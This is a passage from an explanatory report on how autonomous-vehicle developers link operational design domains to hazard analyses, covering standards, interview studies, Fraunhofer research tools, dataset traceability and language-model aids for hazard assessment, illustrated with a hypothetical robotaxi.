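| Taxi hits a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h | 6 | 10% | 0.60 |
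| Rear-end collision with a car | 30 | 1% | 0.30 |

The deaths add up to 0.92, which is within the budget. Each limit is a safety goal, and the set of goals is complete if every possible incident belongs to exactly one type.

The company still needs to link the budget to its ODD. If it allows the taxi on faster roads and the share of pedestrian collisions above 10 km/h that are fatal rises to 15%, the total becomes 1.22 deaths. To stay within the budget, the company would have to cut the limit for those collisions from six to four. An ordinary hazard table has no place to record this dependence on speed. Warg and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the complexity remains, because engineers still have to analyse scenarios and failures to work out how to meet the goals.

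The goals are also hard to verify. To show a rate below six per 100 million hours, a company needs 50 million hours without such a collision, by the earlier rule of three divided by the number of trials. A fleet of 4,000 taxis, each driving 12 hours a day, would take nearly three years to drive that long. The criticism of HARA is convincing, but a company that adopts the alternative has to combine driving records with simulation and other evidence.

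### Harm that a list of hazards can miss

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) questions the definitions of safety that hazard analysis relies on. Under ISO 26262, companies tend to list hazards and reduce the risk from each one until it is acceptable, but the standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. If the taxi had 200 hazards, each causing one death per 10 billion kilometres, the total would be one death per 50 million kilometres. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends considering the total.

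Some harm is hard to see even in the total. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Nobody proved that any of these incidents injured anyone. In a hazard table, a robotaxi that stops in its lane and hits nobody might get the lowest severity rating, even though it may be blocking a fire engine. Koopman and Widen would address this by constraining the robotaxi's behaviour. For example, it might have to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if it calculates no risk of collision.

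Koopman and Widen also object to limiting a safety case to a stated environment. Such a limit works for an aircraft because the pilot is responsible for staying out of extreme weather. A driverless taxi has to recognise its own limits, and it may meet something its designers never thought to exclude. They therefore leave the environment out of their definition of a safety case. The company would have to argue that the taxi responds acceptably even outside its ODD. A tool that measured coverage only inside the ODD would miss part of what the company has to show.

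This is a good reason to record more than injuries and faults, but Koopman and Widen accept that existing techniques for identifying and analysing hazards still apply. In STPA, engineers choose which losses to consider, so the taxi company could add "delays the emergency services" to the list. Patterns such as the cluster of incidents in the Tenderloin are harder to deal with, because they appear only when someone compares many separate events after deployment.

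### Knowledge that companies do not share

Suppose the taxi company buys its cameras and their software from a supplier. Neither company can set the rain limit alone, because the supplier knows how heavy rain affects detection, while the taxi company knows where people cross the road and how often it rains there.

For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 safety experts. Twelve confirmed that carmakers and suppliers do not share all technical information with each other. Eleven said that a supplier's analysis should include only the subsystem it is responsible for. ISO 21448 and UN Regulation 157 recommend STPA, but Nouri and colleagues found that the main guidelines do not explain how several companies should divide the work. They propose a version of STPA in which a supplier's analysis covers its own subsystem, treats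 the others as black boxes and links to the analysis of the whole vehicle.

Two of the three researchers worked at Volvo Cars, and they used mostly closed questions to confirm problems they had already identified. This could have encouraged agreement, especially about the researchers' own proposal. But the experts they questioned had an average of 15 years in the car industry and are unlikely to be wrong about whether companies show each other their designs.

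Knowledge also gets lost within companies. Heyn and colleagues heard that the people who write requirements often have no direct contact with those who implement them. When developers discover that the context has changed, they often have no feedback loop to check whether the change is acceptable. If a perception engineer at the taxi company notices that spray from lorries blinds a sensor, this information may never reach the person who maintains the hazard table.

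Secrecy is only part of the problem. One of Nouri's participants remarked that full transparency was possible only in open-source projects. Yet *Incorporating the Scenario-Based Framework Underpinned by Operational Design Domain (ODD)* (2025) reports that open-source driving systems lack clear ODD descriptions, which leaves users to rely on subjective assumptions even though they can read the code.

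ODD attributes could help companies share necessary information without giving away their designs. A supplier might guarantee that its system "detects an adult at 40 m, at night, in rain up to 10 mm/h". The taxi company could then use this figure in its stopping-distance calculation without learning anything about the neural network. Some suppliers would still resist, because competitors would also learn where the product stops working. A contract can require suppliers to provide this information, which a safety tool can only store.

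### Extending the tools and using them properly

Defenders of existing tools can reply that a company could already do much of this work with them, and that the results depend more on how carefully a team works than on whether its tools are specialised. For example, a company could link its ODD limits to the items that depend on them in its requirements manager, and refuse to approve a change until someone has reviewed the links. Skoglund and colleagues used an ordinary configuration language, and they want ODDs to fit into ordinary testing processes, with concrete operating conditions in each test case. The cases that Wu and colleagues collected are consistent because certified engineers filled in the same fields in structured workshops.

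*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) suggests that carelessness is a real problem. The study interviewed 12 professionals, then another six who evaluated its proposals. One participant said that teams commonly write the software before doing the analysis, and called hazard analysis after the fact "reprehensible". Another said that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires. The study found that attention to safety has to start with management. It concerns a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, not ODDs in particular, so it cannot show whether ODD work has improved since the earlier interviews.

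Some of these shortcuts may be a sensible response to a method that does not fit the work, rather than a sign of poor discipline. One participant said that software can have millions of failure modes, so nobody can complete the failure analysis that the standard seems to demand. The same person thought it made no sense to produce a safety case for each of thousands of updates. Discipline also becomes harder to maintain as a project grows. An engineer might willingly review 600 linked entries after a change to the rain limit, but few would review 30,000 with the same care.

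Language models could take over some of the reading, but Wu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. They gave nine models a driving situation and a malfunction and asked them to complete the HARA. When asked for a direct answer, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for explaining how the hazardous event would arise in that situation. The models often left out important context. The best score for assigning the ASIL was 0.261, on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. When asked to reason step by step, the models wrongly assigned no ASIL to 41% of the hazards at levels A to C, compared with 14.9% when they answered directly.

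Newer models may do better, and finding every entry that mentions rain is easier than rating a hazard. But the models tended to leave out how the surroundings contribute to the danger, which is the kind of information engineers need to trace. An engineer would have to check whether a model had missed an entry that depends on rain without mentioning it, such as a braking test on a "low-friction surface".

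A controlled comparison would show how much the software matters. Researchers could give several teams the same safety documents and the same change to the rain limit. Some teams would use their ordinary tools, and others a tool that links each hazard to measurable ODD attributes. The researchers would record how many affected entries each team found and how long it took.

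## Research tools that link the domain to safety analyses

Fraunhofer IESE has built a tool that could be part of such a comparison. It uses a metamodel, which defines the kinds of objects the software can hold and the links allowed between them. *Concept and Metamodel to Support Cross-Domain Safety Analysis for ODD Expansion* (Reich, Hillen and colleagues, 2023) extended a metamodel for safety work to cover the operating environment as well. Four of the eight researchers worked at Fraunhofer IESE and four at Hitachi.

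### How a metamodel joins rain to a hazard

The metamodel they extended, the Open Dependability Exchange, came out of an EU-funded project. According to *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023), it covers a system's architecture, hazard and risk analysis, fault trees and other failure models, and safety requirements. Companies can use it to pass this information along a supply chain even if they use tools from different vendors.

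Reich and colleagues added an object called a context element, which represents something in the environment, such as heavy rain or a pedestrian. They treat requirements, hazards and fault tree events as kinds of "safety artefact", and an engineer can link any safety artefact to the context elements it depends on. For the taxi, "heavy rain" might have links to:

- the HARA situation in which a pedestrian crosses at night in heavy rain;
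- the fault tree event "camera detects the pedestrian late";
- the requirement to detect a pedestrian at 40 m in rain of up to 10 mm/h.

An engineer can start from "heavy rain" and find all three, or start from the requirement and find every condition it depends on.

Context elements form a hierarchy, so engineers have to create fewer links. If they link "keep a safe distance" to "moving object", the requirement also applies to the pedestrians and vehicles below "moving object" in the hierarchy. An element can have several parents, and each parent link has a field for the reason behind it.

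To compare two environments, engineers also need concepts that apply to both. Reich and colleagues put these in a separate abstract model. For example, "human at risk" covers both a warehouse worker and a city pedestrian. If a company moves its vehicle from the warehouse to the city, software can use this concept to suggest that a requirement about workers may also matter for pedestrians.

### Allowing the taxi to drive in snow

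Suppose the taxi company wants to lift its ban on snow. The engineers copy the existing model of the environment, add four elements, and place each under an abstract concept:

| New element | Abstract concept | Existing element under the same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered road | Slippery surface | Wet road |
| Falling snow | Weather that obscures sensors | Rain |
| Snowbank at the kerb | Object that can hide a pedestrian | Parked car |
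| Snowplough | Vehicle clearing the road | None |

Reich and colleagues' change-impact algorithm would then handle the change as follows:

1. It groups the elements of the old and new models by abstract concept.
2. It lists elements whose concept occurs only in the old model, because the company no longer needs the requirements linked to them. Here there are none, since the ODD has only grown.
3. It lists elements whose concept occurs only in the new model. The snowplough is on this list, so the engineers have to write new requirements for it.
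4. It lists pairs of old and new elements that share a concept, such as wet road and snow-covered road, along with every safety artefact linked to the old element.
5. The engineers decide whether the two elements in each pair are equivalent for the artefact in question, and record their reasons.
6. The algorithm sorts the pairs by these decisions. The company can reuse the artefacts for equivalent pairs and has to write new ones for the rest.

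The fifth step requires engineering knowledge. If the taxi could brake at 2 m/s² on snow, compared with 4 m/s² on a wet road, it would need 55 m to stop from 50 km/h instead of 31 m. A snow-covered road would therefore not be equivalent to a wet one for any requirement about stopping. Even if the taxi could still detect a pedestrian 40 m ahead, it could drive no faster than about 42 km/h and still stop in time.

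If the company has created all the links, the algorithm would flag the hazard-table rows for wet roads, the fault tree events for weak braking and late detection, the 40 m detection requirement, and any speed rule for parked cars. It would also report that nothing covers snowploughs, but it would not write the missing requirements.

### What the algorithm could miss

The engineers compare one pair of elements at a time, but snow changes several things at once. Suppose the taxi slows to 30 km/h beside parked cars so it can stop for someone who steps out 15 m ahead. A snowbank hides people much as parked cars do, so the engineers could reasonably treat the two as equivalent and reuse the rule. From 30 km/h the taxi stops in about 13 m on a wet road, but on snow it needs about 22 m and would hit the pedestrian. Osborne and Hawkins argue that safety analysis should focus on interactions among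 the environment, the system's capabilities and the scenarios it encounters.

Some elements, such as "Pedestrian", look the same in both models although their effects have changed. When snow covers the pavements, more people walk in the road, so the old exposure ratings may be too low.

The algorithm also depends on links that engineers have to create. In the earlier example, a change to the rain limit affected 600 entries. If engineers had linked 95% of them, the algorithm would miss 30. Engineers can easily miss general assumptions when creating links. For example, a safety argument may assume braking of at least 4 m/s² everywhere in the ODD, without a link to any particular road surface.

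The rules that keep the taxi out of snow could cause a different problem, because they have nothing to link to if the old model has no element for snow, which the ODD excluded. The company might then permit snow but forget to change the monitoring software, and the taxi would still pull over when it started to snow.

A change in a number could be harder to notice than a new element. Context elements can have attributes, but the published algorithm compares elements and their parents, not attribute values. If the company raised its rain limit from 10 to 20 mm/h, "rain" would be in both models under the same concept, and the engineers would have to notice the new number themselves.

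### The case study with Hitachi

Reich and colleagues tried the method on a vehicle that could cross an intersection in a warehouse and was meant to do the same on a city street. Hitachi's experts helped model the two environments in separate workshops. The algorithm correctly found that a requirement about item racks was irrelevant in the city and that no requirement covered fire engines.

The example of a police officer shows why people have to judge equivalence. The requirement to keep a safe distance from warehouse workers could also cover the officer, because both are humans at risk. Police officers and warehouse leaders also share a concept, because both impose rules. But a leader affects the vehicle only by directing the workers, while an officer can direct the vehicle itself, so the vehicle needed a new requirement.

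The industry experts compared the method with using the British ODD taxonomy without a linked model. They thought the abstract concepts improved the models and the output helped engineers decide what to do next. Reich and colleagues did not measure how much time the method saved or how many affected requirements it found, because they thought such a test would cost too much for such early research. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is a worked example with qualitative feedback, and Hitachi was involved in both the research and the case study.

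The case study also did not settle how finely to divide the environment. Behaviour requirements may need to distinguish people by how predictable they are, while perception requirements depend more on what people look like. Hillen and colleagues address this problem in their later work on guide questions.

### safeTbox and the services around it

Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* describes how engineers can use safeTbox, the institute's safety engineering program, to link elements of the environment to HARA situations and to events in component fault trees. Each component fault tree covers one component, such as a camera, so engineers can reuse it when they put that component in another vehicle.

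These links also let engineers determine how much of the environment a HARA or SOTIF analysis covers. This means safeTbox would pass two of the six earlier tests, links and coverage, while no commercial tool was shown to pass both.

Sparx Systems already sells safeTbox as an add-on to the modelling program Enterprise Architect, and says it provides a single repository for hazard analysis, failure analysis, safety concepts and safety cases. Fraunhofer IESE's *System safety with safeTbox, the STPA modeling tool* (2024) also presents it as a tool for STPA. It is unclear whether the version on sale includes the links to the environment.

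Fraunhofer IESE reports that it has tested and refined its approaches in projects with automotive and machinery companies, but gives no results. It also sells training, help with writing ODDs and reviews of existing ones, so it has good reason to present the method favourably. Work for paying customers might also expose weaknesses that a research example would not.

Fraunhofer IESE converted an example system from Bosch, an industrial partner, into a Digital Dependability Identity, a machine-readable model that keeps a system's design and safety analyses together. The institute then added change-impact links and a web interface, and evaluated the prototype on the same example. Bosch's involvement suggests that carmakers' suppliers want help tracing changes. However, the published description covers changes to a system and its analyses and does not mention ODD attributes.

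Outside Fraunhofer IESE, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built similar links into their formal ODD for valet parking. They aligned the ODD with OpenODD, which may make it easier to exchange with other software. Their similar design gives some support to the idea of such links, but it does not show that the links help engineers work better.

### Managing definitions

A company needs an organized ODD definition before it can link the ODD to anything else. Fraunhofer IKS's *Railway AI Systems* describes another Fraunhofer institute's program for writing and comparing ODDs, the ODD Workbench. Engineers write their taxonomy and ODD in a text language, much like code, and can keep both under version control. They can also put general descriptions of people and buildings in separate layers, then combine the layers for a particular project.

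The program keeps limits and situations in separate layers. A restriction layer might allow rain of up to 10 mm/h, while an instance layer might record current rainfall as 6 to 8 mm/h, a range that allows for sensor error.

Mapping layers connect the different names that groups use for the same thing. Suppose the taxi's perception team labels images "person", while its ODD uses "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Engineers can record how the terms relate, and the program can then generate a script to translate the labels and show overlaps and gaps between ODDs, or between an ODD and test data. Someone still has to decide whether a person on an electric scooter belongs under "pedestrian", and a wrong mapping would make the coverage look better than it is.

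Fraunhofer IKS shows example screens from its workbench but reports no user trial or measurements. It developed the workbench with public funding, but Fraunhofer institutes also do contract research, so it may benefit if companies adopt the approach.

### Arguing that the definition is good enough

The workbench came from safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, by researchers at Fraunhofer IKS and Siemens, adds a way to use the ODD in a safety argument. The researchers define the ODD, maintain it during development, and collect evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. For the taxi, consistency would mean, for example, that no part of the ODD allows a road that another part forbids.

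An engineer could attach a reason and a piece of evidence to each part of the definition, instead of citing only "ODD, version 3" in the safety case. If the definition were then changed to permit snow, a reviewer could ask for new evidence that the description of winter conditions was complete.

The researchers showed that the approach was feasible on one industrial use case, a fully automated rail system. This is more realistic than an invented example, but Siemens, which makes trains, took part in the research. Trains also follow fixed tracks, and their operators have more control over who else uses the tracks, so it may be harder to argue that an ODD is complete for a city street.

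### Scenarios from a domain model

*Towards a Scenario Toolkit for Autonomous Systems* (Naja, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents the Operational Domain Modeling Environment, a graphical program for deriving scenarios from a model of everything that could occur. The researchers work at Clausthal University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center, and do not advertise any services with the tool.

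Engineers first draw the possibilities as a tree. For the taxi, the tree for a street might include the road surface, weather and pedestrians. The surface can be dry, wet or snow-covered, there can be zero to three pedestrians, and visibility can take one of five values. Engineers then "prune" the tree by choosing one surface, a number of pedestrians and a visibility value, which leaves one scenario. Even this small tree gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 scenarios, so the program includes a scenario manager for sorting them.

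The user can give each scenario a risk value and add remarks, but this is weaker than a link to a hazard analysis. If someone rates a snowy scenario as low-risk and the fault tree later shows that the risk is higher, they have to remember to change the rating.

Naja and colleagues illustrate the program with a toy model that includes an airframe and engines, and report no user trial. When they published the paper, they had not yet implemented the ODD function and were still developing the connection to simulators. Later work on the tool, for aviation, extracts an ODD in the OpenODD format and translates it into rules for a monitor.

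### Tracing an ODD to training data

When the taxi company permits snow, it must also check whether its perception system was trained on enough snowy images. Rabe proposes a five-step method in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*. Engineers describe the ODD in ordinary language, identify its dimensions, turn it into a formal set of scenarios, compare an existing dataset with those dimensions, and remove unnecessary data or collect what is missing.

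Each scenario combines the vehicle's possible movements, the other road users and the environment. Let $\sigma(s)$ be the set of images that show scenario $s$. A basic requirement for coverage is that no scenario lacks an image:

$$|\sigma(s)| \ge 1 \quad \text{for every scenario } s.$$

A stricter requirement replaces 1 with a minimum number $n$. If the taxi company has only 12 images of pedestrians crossing at night in snow and requires 500, it knows to collect more of them. Rabe also wants to check that the dataset represents the ODD without bias. The links work in both directions, so an engineer who discovers that 50 images have the wrong weather label can find the scenarios that depended on them.

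Removing all data from outside the ODD could cause problems. A taxi whose ODD excludes snow still has to recognise snow in order to stop, so its engineers should keep some snowy images. They would need separate data requirements for monitoring the ODD boundary.

Rabe's 2026 conference paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis at Ilmenau University of Technology. The abstract describes a substantial reduction in data while preserving performance, but tests on the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes are still among the next steps. Rabe does not offer related services.

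An earlier prototype extends the trace to the safety case. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension to FASTEN, a safety engineering program. Given a change in the inputs that a machine-learning component must handle, the software analyses how the change affects datasets, performance requirements and the argument that the data are sufficient, then recommends what engineers should do. The researchers, who included one from Bosch, demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector. This is closer to what the taxi company needs than a link to the dataset alone, though the demonstration was again by the developers.

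### Language models as assistants

Creating all these links and analysing hundreds of situations takes a lot of work. *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Hillen, Helten and Reich, 2024) proposes using a language model for part of the HARA, with a tool called LASAR. Fraunhofer IESE's *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)* explains the workflow.

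The model uses the preliminary ODD and a description of the system to sort a catalogue of situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and an engineer checks the sorting. For each relevant situation, the model then proposes ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and examples. The engineer can approve or change the ratings, and the program enters the result in the HARA table.

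The engineer has to check the situations marked as irrelevant with particular care, because they receive no further analysis. If the model discarded 300 situations and was wrong about 1% of them, three relevant situations would be lost unless the engineer noticed them. Reading all 300 carefully would prevent this but would also take up some of the time that LASAR is meant to save.

In the case study, engineers found the model's reasons and proposed ratings helpful. Fraunhofer IESE reports that they also had more confidence in the resulting HARA, but it gives no figures for time saved or errors found. Greater confidence could be harmful if the ratings were wrong, and Hillen and colleagues warn that the models' output is not reliable enough without human review. Fraunhofer IESE invites companies to partner with it and integrate LASAR into their own processes.

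Raeisdanaei and colleagues, who did not develop LASAR, suggest that their STPA framework could supply it with input, but they doubt that language models can reason well about matters such as severity.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes the same three ratings as LASAR, though they did not test LASAR itself. They compared nine models, each with two kinds of prompt, against simple fixed rules. The controllability rule used only whether a driver was present and whether the other road user was within a safe distance, yet it scored higher than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. A similarly simple severity rule scored higher than 12 of them, but every combination scored higher than the exposure rule.

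Explanations did not make the ratings reliable either, since the models wrongly assigned no ASIL more often when they reasoned step by step. In one case, a vehicle was already slowing down and a pedestrian was crossing 33 m ahead. The experts thought a collision would be easy to avoid and rated the hazard ASIL B, but the model rated it ASIL D. An engineer using LASAR should rate at least some situations before seeing the model's proposal, since a detailed explanation can make a wrong rating look convincing. LASAR's own prompts or a newer model might do better, but someone would have to test them on cases with known answers.

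The ODD Agent uses language models to draft the ODD itself. Fraunhofer IKS's *How to ensure safe operating conditions around robots?* describes how it works for industrial robots. Some components examine photographs from several angles, while others search safety documents for limits and requirements. Another component combines the results into a structured form, records the source of each entry, and marks missing or uncertain fields. The user can correct an entry in ordinary language, for example by saying that there is no sunlight because the robot works indoors.

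The recorded sources make the draft easier to check, but the draft can still be wrong. If someone adapted the agent for the taxi and gave it photographs taken in July, it could correctly describe the road as dry but leave out snow. An engineer would have to check whether the pictures and documents represented the whole year, whether each limit applied to this vehicle, and whether the form had a field for everything that mattered. Fraunhofer IKS reports no accuracy measurements or user trial, and the published application does not involve road vehicles.

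### Signs of wider use

A taxonomy has seen the clearest adoption so far. In May 2025 DIN, the German standards body, issued a specification for describing the ODD of fully automated trains. According to Fraunhofer IKS, which chaired the work, the specification standardised the taxonomy and method developed in the safe.trAIn project. VDE lists Siemens and three TÜV inspection companies among the project's members. Their participation suggests that the taxonomy meets a practical need, although a company can follow the specification without using the ODD Workbench.

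Researchers outside Fraunhofer have also built on the Open Dependability Exchange. *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel* (2025), by Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues at universities in Brazil, Sweden and Norway, extends the format to represent attacks and accidental faults together, with an autonomous vehicle as the example. The paper does not test the links between safety analyses and an ODD. A company could test them by adding snow to a real vehicle's ODD, asking engineers who had no part in developing safeTbox to use it to find the affected analyses, and counting the ones they miss.
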